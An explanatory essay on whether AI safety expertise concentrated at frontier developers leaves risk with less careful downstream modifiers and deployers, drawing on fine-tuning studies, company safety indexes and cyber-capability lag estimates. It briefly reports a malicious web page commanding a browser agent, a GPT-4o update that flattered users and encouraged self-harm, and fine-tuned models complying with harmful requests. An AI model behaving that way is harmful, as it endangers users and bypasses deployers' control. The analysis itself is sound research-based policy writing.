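# Concentrated AI Safety Expertise and the Risk from Less Careful Deployers

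## The argument and its terms

Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable AI models or ones close to them. These companies also employ many of the people who know how to find and reduce the dangers in such models. Many more companies, public bodies and private users have access to models of similar ability, but most have no such experts. Some writers on AI governance infer that as the frontier developers become more careful, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from everyone else who has these models.

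A firm of fifteen people that sells software to medical clinics might download a capable model that anyone may copy and train it a little further on its own records of conversations between patients and doctors. It might then check that the answers sound medically sensible and give the model to customers, even though nobody on staff could test what else the training had changed.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *SafeTune*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, further on 8,000 patient-doctor consultations. Its score on a medical exam benchmark fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%. But its refusals of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard test set, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began answering questions about making illegal drugs. A firm that checked only medical accuracy would have missed the drop in refusals.

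Researchers who knew how to make the repair could do it quickly. One method brought refusals back up to 72.0% in about four seconds of computing and left the medical score intact. But when the same researchers applied a different repair at full strength, without calibrating it, refusals fell to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%. So the firm probably lacks computing power less than it lacks someone who would know to look for the problem, or notice that a fix had made things worse.

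A larger model also did badly. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a version trained further on medical text. The medical version did worse on every safety measure. In a small sample of 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographics, it gave biased judgments in 13 pairs, compared with 6 for the original.

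The documents that come with a download would not help the firm much. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Nearly all had a model card, a page describing the model, and 75.2% of the cards had something on safety. Often that was a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no information on how it had been tested or when its protections fail. Only 21.2% referred to a policy on acceptable use.

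### Models, weights and safeguards

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, they run huge amounts of text, images or other data through a network of connected numerical units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. The adjusted connection strengths are the model's weights, or parameters, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

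Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data after the original training, for example to make the model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or draft contracts. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model further. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite research estimating that this typically costs less than 1% of what the original training cost.

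A developer can let others use its model in two main ways. It can offer hosted access, keeping the weights on computers that it or a cloud partner controls while customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model through the API without giving them the weights. Or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access between fully closed and fully open, but the most important step for safety is the release of the weights.

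The step matters because some safeguards sit outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or staff who watch for abuse and close accounts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that a person running the weights on their own machine can trivially disable these protections. A model-level safeguard is part of the weights themselves, so every copy includes it. Examples are a trained tendency to refuse and a lack of knowledge about a subject the developer kept out of the training data. Further training can still undo a model-level safeguard, and tamper resistance measures how much effort that takes. A default safeguard, whether inside or outside the model, is one that stays on unless the deployer turns it off.

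A developer that hosts its model can also reverse an update. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues record at more than 3 million downloads a month.

### Safety capacity

Safety capacity means the people, tools, computing power, model access and internal authority that an organisation needs to find and reduce the dangers of an AI system. An organisation can have some of these and lack others, and what it lacks often limits its safety work.

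Safety expertise starts with people, because somebody has to know what could go wrong. The essay *The factory gate fallacy*, whose author takes one side in a live debate over whether deployers need their own experts, says the necessary skills include designing tests, analysing hazards, monitoring a system in use and responding when it fails. Good tools cannot replace this judgment. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusals on general safety tests fell by only 4 points. On tests written for lending, however, it refused none of the prompts that invited unfair lending and cited traits such as sex or religion in 96% of its answers. The original model already did poorly on these tests, with refusals at 8.3% and biased justifications at 67%, so fine-tuning worsened a fault that a general test would have missed in either version.

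Computing power matters more than the four-second repair suggests. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a sound estimate of a fine-tuned model's safety takes several rounds of training and testing under different settings. Computing power is also limited at frontier developers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes how their safety research competes for the same chips as paying customers and the training of stronger models.

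Access is another separate matter. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that has fine-tuned a model only through an API may be unable to see that it has weakened a safeguard, or to fix it. Authority is perhaps the easiest item on the list to forget. If a safety team finds a serious fault the day before a launch, it needs the power to stop the launch.

None of this is the same as having a policy. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which Bengio and colleagues describe as documents about how companies plan to manage risks as their models improve. A framework is evidence of intention, but companies have reasons to publish one whether or not they can deliver on it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these policies as a mainstream signal of responsible risk management. A company could publish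 an excellent framework and employ nobody able to carry it out. Good intentions are even weaker evidence of that ability, since the firm with the medical model also had good intentions.

### Four kinds of laggard

A laggard is a developer, modifier or deployer whose safety practice is much weaker than that of the leaders at similar capability. The term refers to safety practice, so a technically brilliant company can be a laggard. Laggards come in four kinds, which differ in what they control.

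**Follower developers** train their own capable models some months behind the frontier. Because they hold the weights and training data, they could in principle build any safeguard that the leaders build. A company that trails in capability does not necessarily trail in safety. For example, Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, worked with the safety organisation Concordia AI to write a detailed scheme for managing the risks of open release, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Whether a follower does what its published plans describe has to be checked separately for each company.

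**Downstream modifiers**, such as the medical software firm, change another developer's model before using or sharing it. Nobody has a good count of them, but Williams and colleagues put them in the thousands and observe that Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently altered versions of existing ones. European law mostly treats modifiers as users rather than providers. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, a modifier takes on a model provider's duties only if the change used more than a third of the original training compute, a threshold that hardly any fine-tuning comes near.

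A deployer is anyone who puts a model to use, usually one that somebody else trained. **Deployers building on a hosted model** do not change its weights. A bank, for example, might send loan applications to the model through an API. The developer can still filter and monitor use of the model, and can cut off access. But the bank decides what data the model receives, which actions it may take and whether a person checks the result, and the developer sees little of that.

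**Individual users of open weights** run a downloaded model on their own or rented machines, outside any organisation and without a provider monitoring their use. Bengio and colleagues expect that many lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. They may not need the skill, because one person can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for others. Tse and colleagues argue, however, that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power and expertise that the misuse risk from them lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

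One organisation can belong to several kinds at once or move quickly from one to another. A clinic that uses a hosted chatbot is a deployer. If it then downloads a model and fine-tunes it on its own notes, it becomes a modifier and faces new problems.

### Unable or unwilling

Actors of all four kinds can also be divided into those who are unable to be safe and those who are unwilling. Williams and colleagues draw a similar line between modifiers who raise risk by accident and those who do it on purpose. The distinction matters for remedies because an actor who is merely unable will welcome a safeguard that works without expertise and leave it switched on, while an unwilling one will switch it off if that is easy.

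A skilled company that skips its tests to ship a month sooner belongs with the unwilling, even though nobody there wishes harm on anyone, because it has the staff, tools and chips to run the tests and chooses not to. Bengio and colleagues describe the pressure on such a company, which may lose customers to a less cautious rival if it delays a release for more testing. Safety capacity includes authority, which the company's safety team evidently lacks, so one could say the team is unable and the management unwilling. Management is the part to look at when predicting what the company will do. A rule that also bound its rivals might change the company's behavior, but more training for its testers would not.

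A careful hospital with no machine-learning staff is mostly the opposite case, willing and unable, but it does have some of the relevant expertise. Its doctors can recognise a dangerous answer about drug doses better than most engineers at a frontier developer can, and Williams and colleagues list sector knowledge among the things that the original developers tend to lack. However, the hospital cannot tell whether an update changed the model's behaviour in cases its doctors never tried. It could pay for help with this, which would make its inability partly a budget decision. A hospital that learns of the gap, can afford to close it and carries on without doing so has started to become unwilling.

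A person who wants to do harm but has no technical skill can download a model from which somebody else has already removed the safeguards. Alone, this person could not have been dangerous, despite being unwilling to be safe. Because one laggard can use the results of another's skill, counting only the people who could remove the safeguards themselves understates the number who can use a model without them.

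### The numbered argument

An early version of the worry concerned rival developers. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, described the bind of a cautious one: move too fast and you may cause a catastrophe, move too slowly and someone less careful may cause it instead. Widened to take in modifiers, deployers and users, the argument runs:

1. A few frontier developers hold most of the safety capacity.
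2. Dangerous capability spreads to others faster than safety capacity does.
3. Safeguards do not reliably survive the journey downstream, from the developer to whoever ends up using the model.
4. The resulting risk is large beside the risk that the leaders create themselves.

Therefore making the leaders safer is not enough.

The argument concludes only that the leaders' own safety work would not be enough, even if it is the most valuable work there is. Different premises matter for different laggards. A follower that trains its own model never received the leaders' safeguards, so the loss of safeguards in transit hardly matters in its case, while the speed at which capability spreads matters a great deal. For the medical software firm, nearly the reverse is true. Someone could therefore reject the argument for one group and accept it for another.

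Each premise could be false. Concentration would be a mistake if followers and deployers already had comparable capacity, or could readily buy or borrow it. There are some signs that they can borrow it. Seth and colleagues at Lexsi Labs, which is not a frontier developer, have released their testing and repair tools free for research and audit, though not for commercial exploitation. But the botched repair showed that such tools still need someone who can use them.

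The claim about speed compares two delays. Capability lag is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and appearing in a follower's model. Safety lag is the time between leaders adopting a safety practice and followers adopting it. If leaders adopt a safeguard on the day the matching capability appears, followers have the capability without the safeguard for a period equal to the safety lag minus the capability lag. For example, a hypothetical capability lag of nine months and safety lag of twenty-four months would leave fifteen months of exposure. If the safety lag is shorter than the capability lag, there is no exposure and the premise fails. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Benchmarks of general ability are an imperfect guide to dangerous abilities,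 which could spread more slowly, and there is no comparably simple figure for the safety lag.

The premise is that safeguards do not reliably survive the move from developer to deployer, so a few models that keep their safeguards through fine-tuning would not refute it. It would be refuted if people without safety expertise had a dependable method for preserving safeguards when they modify a model, or if nearly all dangerous use ran through hosted models whose external safeguards held. The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed and leaves the question open. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning made three model families less safe and one, UltraMedical, consistently safer. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on narrow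 tasks mostly left refusals intact, while training on general instructions weakened them. Repeat runs with the same model and data differed by up to 26 percentage points in how often the model complied with harmful requests.

The claim that laggards pose more risk than leaders is the hardest part of the argument to settle, and the conclusion depends on it most. It would be false if most of the danger came from the leaders' own systems. That is conceivable, since leading companies run models internally that are more capable than any they sell. Tse and colleagues also leave loss of human control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The claim would also be false if laggards, however careless, did little damage. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm by downstream developers "surprisingly scarce" in 2025, and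 suggested that the difficulty of tracing a harm to a particular modification might be one reason. The harm is clear in at least one area. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is grave evidence about misuse of image models, but it does not show how much risk laggards would pose with the most capable language models, which are the usual focus of the argument.

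## How unevenly AI companies practise safety, and whether followers catch up

Comparisons of AI companies' safety work mostly score what the companies publish. Outsiders can read a test report, but they can rarely find out how many people ran the tests or whether any of them could have stopped the launch. The scores are therefore indirect evidence on whether a few frontier developers hold most of the safety capacity. They are better evidence on the safety lag, because publishing a test or a policy is itself a practice, and publication dates show when each company took it up.

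### Nine companies graded

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the broadest range of practices. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic risks from AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains, and the institute averaged the grades into a score on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

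| Company | Score | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D | F | F | D- |
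| Mistral | 0.33 | not graded | F | F | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored well above the other six companies on safety. Google DeepMind's score was about one and a half times Meta's and more than twice Z.ai's. In risk assessment, which covers how companies test their models for danger, all three leaders earned a C+, while four of the other six failed. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

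The leaders' grades are still poor. None scored above a D+ on existential safety, which concerns how a company would keep control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model makes people better at causing harm, and almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. The leaders may therefore have too little safety capacity for their own models, even if they hold most of what exists.

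The gap between the leaders and the other companies grew slightly between the winter and summer editions. Meta was the only company in the table to move towards the leaders, rising from D to D+ and from sixth place to fourth. xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F, and Z.ai fell from D to D-. OpenAI apparently fell too, though the index's results section still shows a C+ beside the same score. A change of one grade in half a year is weak evidence of a trend, especially as the institute added a reviewer and two indicators between editions.

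Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Mistral, the French developer that came last, objected that the index penalises open-source efforts. Mistral said that businesses using its open-weight models can build in the controls their situation requires. How reassuring this is depends on how many of those businesses know how to build such controls. Axios also pointed out that several of the reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI, which may make them harsher graders, though not obviously harsher on Mistral than on Anthropic.

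### Agents and open-weight models

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for example by operating a web browser. Most companies that sell agents are deployers, because they build them on another developer's model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of public information on each agent, eight of them about safety, and gave the companies four weeks to send corrections.

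Of the 240 safety entries, eight for each of 30 AI agents, 135 contained no information. No internal safety results were found for 25 of the agents, and no information on third-party testing was found for 23. Only Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had information in one each. Only four agents had their own system card, a document in which the developer reports its tests, and all four agents came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

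A company that builds on Claude or GPT benefits from the developer's testing of the model. But an agent's behaviour also depends on the tools and permissions the company adds, and Staufer and colleagues argue that testing the model alone can give false assurance. They found no safety evaluation of Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, which carries out tasks with little opportunity for the user to step in, although security researchers showed in 2025 that a malicious web page could give it commands. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents had the least safety information, with 66% of entries missing. Many of these platforms offer optional guardrails that customers must set up themselves, which leaves the work to people even further removed from frontier expertise.

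Developers that release weights do little better. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluation practices suit hosted models and overlook the risks particular to open weights. They propose practices of their own, and they checked 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026 against four of them. One family met all four, and most met none, even though a family could have met one or two by accident. The proposal came out after the models did, so the developers broke no rule by falling short of it.

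Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained the model for misuse to find out how dangerous a determined person could make it. It consulted outside reviewers, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six urgent ones. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it ran no such training on GPT-5.5, whose weights it has not released, because it considers other tests enough for a hosted model. Its staff could choose tests to suit how each model would be released, which takes more skill than running a standard benchmark.

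### Early and late signatories

These snapshots can't show whether followers are catching up. One way to check is to compare companies that made the same promises at different times. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangers, protecting their weights and marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024.

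The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, and the September group averaged 44.6%.

The gap between the two groups seems mostly to reflect a difference between a few large developers and everyone else, rather than a lag. The groups signed only two months apart, and both had more than 15 months to act. The first group consists of Inflection and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety. The six members averaged 74.4%, but Inflection scored 36.7%, level with the weakest of the September group, so signing early seems to have done little by itself.

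Some of that difference may come from the scoring. Only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting, so a company could meet the other seven without disclosing it and earn no points. The commitments also suited some companies badly. A company that trains no models of its own has few weights to protect and can lose points for that. A company whose models don't generate audio or images automatically passes the watermarking indicators, but this helped several of the later signatories, so it cannot explain their lower scores.

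### The spread of safety frameworks

Safety frameworks provide a better record over time. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

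That is fast for a voluntary practice, and it stopped short of several companies that matter to the argument. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name six that made the Seoul promise and had published nothing, among them Mistral and Zhipu AI, the company now called Z.ai. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. When the Future of Life Institute closed its evidence in June 2026, none of these four had a published framework. (Z.ai told the institute that it had no official framework yet, despite its work with Concordia AI.)

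By then 33 months had passed since the first framework. If the capability lag of the best open-weight models is under a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, then these followers had the capability but no framework for at least 21 months. This figure probably overstates the danger, because leaders wrote their early frameworks in anticipation of abilities that their models did not yet have, so followers' models were not dangerous for the whole of that time either. A follower without a framework may also still run good tests.

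METR found that all twelve published frameworks describe deployment safeguards and some kind of accountability, but that their other commitments vary. Nine set capability thresholds above which stronger protection would be needed, eight state conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to tests that bring out a model's full abilities. The commitments that would constrain a company most, or take the most skill to carry out, are the least common.

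Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored each company's framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%), followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The criteria were deliberately demanding, so the differences between companies matter more than the low scores overall.

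The third place of G42, an Emirati company, is hard to interpret because SaferAI helped write its framework. A newcomer may be able to overtake Google DeepMind on paper by taking good advice, or SaferAI may have rated the framework favourably because it had helped write it. SaferAI also gave the Future of Life Institute its evidence on frameworks, and the agent index and the RAND review share an author, Stephen Casper. Agreement among these studies is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

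A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. On governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Anyone can read these provisions, and a company doesn't need machine-learning talent to put an executive in charge of risk, yet the median score for having such an officer was zero. At least part of the gap in governance therefore seems to come from unwillingness.

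Followers can also adopt a practice without writing a policy about it. In 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 over cyber risk. Frontier developers had begun that year to restrict models with strong hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. If Z.ai was following their example, the safety lag for this practice was only months, far shorter than for frameworks. This is encouraging, but it is a single case so far, and government pressure or the company's own caution could have led to the same decision. Nobody can recall weights once they are released, so a delay protects people only if someone uses the time to make the model safer or to prepare defences against it.

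### How practice travels

The effect of law on companies' safety practices is the easiest to trace. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's code of practice requires its signatories to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. According to RAND's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have also had to evaluate systemic risks since August 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as deadlines approached.

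The institute also attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership. It meant this as a criticism, but the finding also suggests that law can raise standards at companies that would not lead by themselves. The effect has limits, since DeepSeek works under the same Chinese rules and failed. Mistral came last under European rules, though a framework that a company files with the AI Office may never become public. Tech Policy Press reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of new models apparently excludes open-weight models, which many followers release.

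In the agent index, 25 of the 30 agents met at least one recognised compliance standard, and the common ones concern information security. Only five disclosed internal safety results. This pattern would make sense if business customers insist on proof that their data is secure but seldom ask to see safety tests. If so, customers could put strong pressure on companies to disclose safety results once they learned to ask for them.

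Research and tools that leaders publish reach some deployers. HubSpot, a marketing software company, protects its Breeze agents with PurpleLlama, a set of safety tools that Meta offers freely. Staufer and colleagues found no published results on how well the protection works in HubSpot's product, so this is evidence that deployers adopt the tools, but little evidence that they have the skill to use them. Written guidance seems to spread less well. The Frontier Model Forum publishes reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, yet companies outside the forum averaged only 40.7% on the White House commitments.

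It is hard to tell how much imitation mattered, because followers wrote their frameworks after promising to do so in Seoul and while lawmakers were preparing to require them. Meta may be the best example of imitation. Its rise in the index came with a more detailed framework, more internal and external testing, and rewards for outsiders who find flaws that bear on catastrophic risk. The leaders already had all of these in some form. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but more than half of the companies took part in the latest survey, up from hardly any at first.

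Safety staff who change employers presumably take their methods with them. A single experienced hire could matter a great deal to a small company, but none of these studies tracks people between jobs, so it is unknown how much safety practice spreads this way.

### Leaders' weaker pledges

Leading companies can also lower the standard. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic had committed to such a pause, but under the third version of its policy, from February 2026, it will only consider one, depending partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to rivals. The institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier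 versions of its framework, and one of them wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The 34% that put Anthropic at the top of Stelling and colleagues' list was for its older policy, which included a promise to stop. Anthropic has since weakened that promise, so a follower that copies its policy now commits to less than it would have in 2025.

One argument for the change is that a company that stops alone faces the bind Karnofsky described. But a pledge that depends on what competitors do gives the least careful of them some influence over everyone's standards. Stelling and colleagues raise the same concern about several frameworks that measure risk relative to other companies, since the frameworks could all loosen together without any company breaking its commitments.

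It is less clear that followers are copying the retreat, because they have sometimes retreated without a leader's example. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyber abilities. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out, half a year before Anthropic changed its policy. Meta weakened its pause pledge and still improved its overall grade, so a company can catch up with the leaders on most practices while joining them in weakening the one that would burden it most.

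### Disclosure and capacity

A firm can be careful without publishing anything about it. It may have nobody to write reports, or it may treat its tests as trade secrets. A firm that sells one narrow tool built on a well-tested model may not need many tests of its own. If such firms are common, the studies have measured how much firms publish rather than how careful they are, and large companies with policy departments publish more.

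This objection has considerable merit. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. The four companies at the bottom of its index are the only four that did not return its survey, and returning the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Rankings also depend on which documents an assessor reads. Meta is a point ahead of Google DeepMind in the study of frameworks but far behind it in the index.

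The index's current harms domain depends more on what companies do than on what they document. It includes other researchers' benchmark tests of the models, along with safety incidents, privacy and military work. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both failed on risk assessment, received a C- for current harms, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. The overall scores of these two Chinese companies probably exaggerate how far behind they are. This doesn't apply to DeepSeek and Mistral, whose models also did badly on the benchmarks.

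Companies are also selective about what they report. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations, and all five had signed in the first group. A company with nobody to write reports would have reported neither, and one with good safety results would have a commercial reason to publish them. Omitting only the safety evaluations is therefore modest evidence that the results are poor or do not exist. Publication can also make a company look better than it is. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it then released Grok 4 without a model card.

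The leaders probably do practise safety more thoroughly than most followers, but by a smaller margin than the scores suggest. The objection still applies almost fully to small deployers and modifiers. An agent was eligible for the index only if it attracted wide public interest, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to a recognised group of AI companies. The other company rankings cover nine, twelve and sixteen well-known companies. A fifteen-person firm that fine-tunes a medical model would not qualify for any of these lists.

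### What a direct measure would count

A direct measure of safety capacity would start with a count of staff. The Future of Life Institute asked each company how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on the immediate safety of its products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed their teams without giving their sizes. Surveys that ask deployers about their governance staff come closer to a count but provide little information about technical skill.

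The measure would also record how much computing power those people can use and whether they can examine the model's weights or only send it questions. Authority is harder to count, but launches that a safety team delayed or stopped are evidence of it. Even the leading companies have shown the public little of this. Wang and colleagues credited only Google and Inflection, not OpenAI or Anthropic, with empowering their trust and safety teams.

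Headcounts would still be misleading in places, since a company that trains nothing needs fewer experts than one that does. A test of skill would be fairer. An evaluator could give each organisation a model with a known fault, such as the drop in refusals that medical fine-tuning caused in Seth and colleagues' experiment, and record whether the staff find it, how long they take and whether their repair works. A small firm that publishes nothing could then show its competence. To measure the safety lag, the evaluator would record when each company first carried out a practice rather than when it promised to, since the two dates can be years apart.

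Such results should be reported alongside the existing scores, not combined with them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, recommends reporting documentation, transparency and measured behaviour separately, so that a well-written policy cannot offset a model's bad behaviour. Measuring behaviour is the expensive part. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are hard to evaluate comprehensively because there are so many and new ones keep arriving, and that testing a model against tampering means paying to retrain it. Testing a random sample from each group of developers and modifiers would cost far less and be enough to compare the groups.

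## How long dangerous capabilities stay with the leaders

Followers match the leaders' capabilities within months, but have taken years to copy some of their safety practices, if at all. Evaluators estimate the capability lag by running older closed models and newer open-weight models on the same tests, finding the first closed model that did as well as each open-weight model, and counting the time between the two releases.

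*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with a general index of model ability. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and its score matched that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By December 3, Kimi was still the best open-weight model, and 93 days had passed since Fable's release. The 64 days measure how long this capability took to spread, and the 93 days measure how dated the best open-weight model had become. Published lags can use either measure, which may explain differences of a month or two between them.

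The choice of tests can matter more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On a public test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, which suggests no lag. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Developers may train on public tests, deliberately or not, and a test can't separate strong models if they all score near the top. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) against measuring every past model on one fixed set of benchmarks, for the related reason that each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

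CAISI borrows a method from human exams. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when the two are equal. It then finds the values that best fit all the results. For general ability, those results came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. On CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve the task about 91% of the time.

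### The lag in hacking ability

Hacking is the best-measured dangerous capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models for it since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking. The lag was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

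The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The open models were further behind on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even at release. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a stalled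 model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

CAISI agrees with AISI that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber ability, at the level of Opus 4.6. It found a longer lag in general ability, with GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. An earlier CAISI (2026) evaluation, published in May, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in general ability, while AISI measured a lag of five months on short cyber tasks. For these two models, hacking ability seems to have spread faster than general ability.

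Later results don't all fit that pattern. In July the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the 28.5 steps that the best American models managed. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The security company Irregular also tested Kimi K3, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap less to missing knowledge than to unreliability over long operations.

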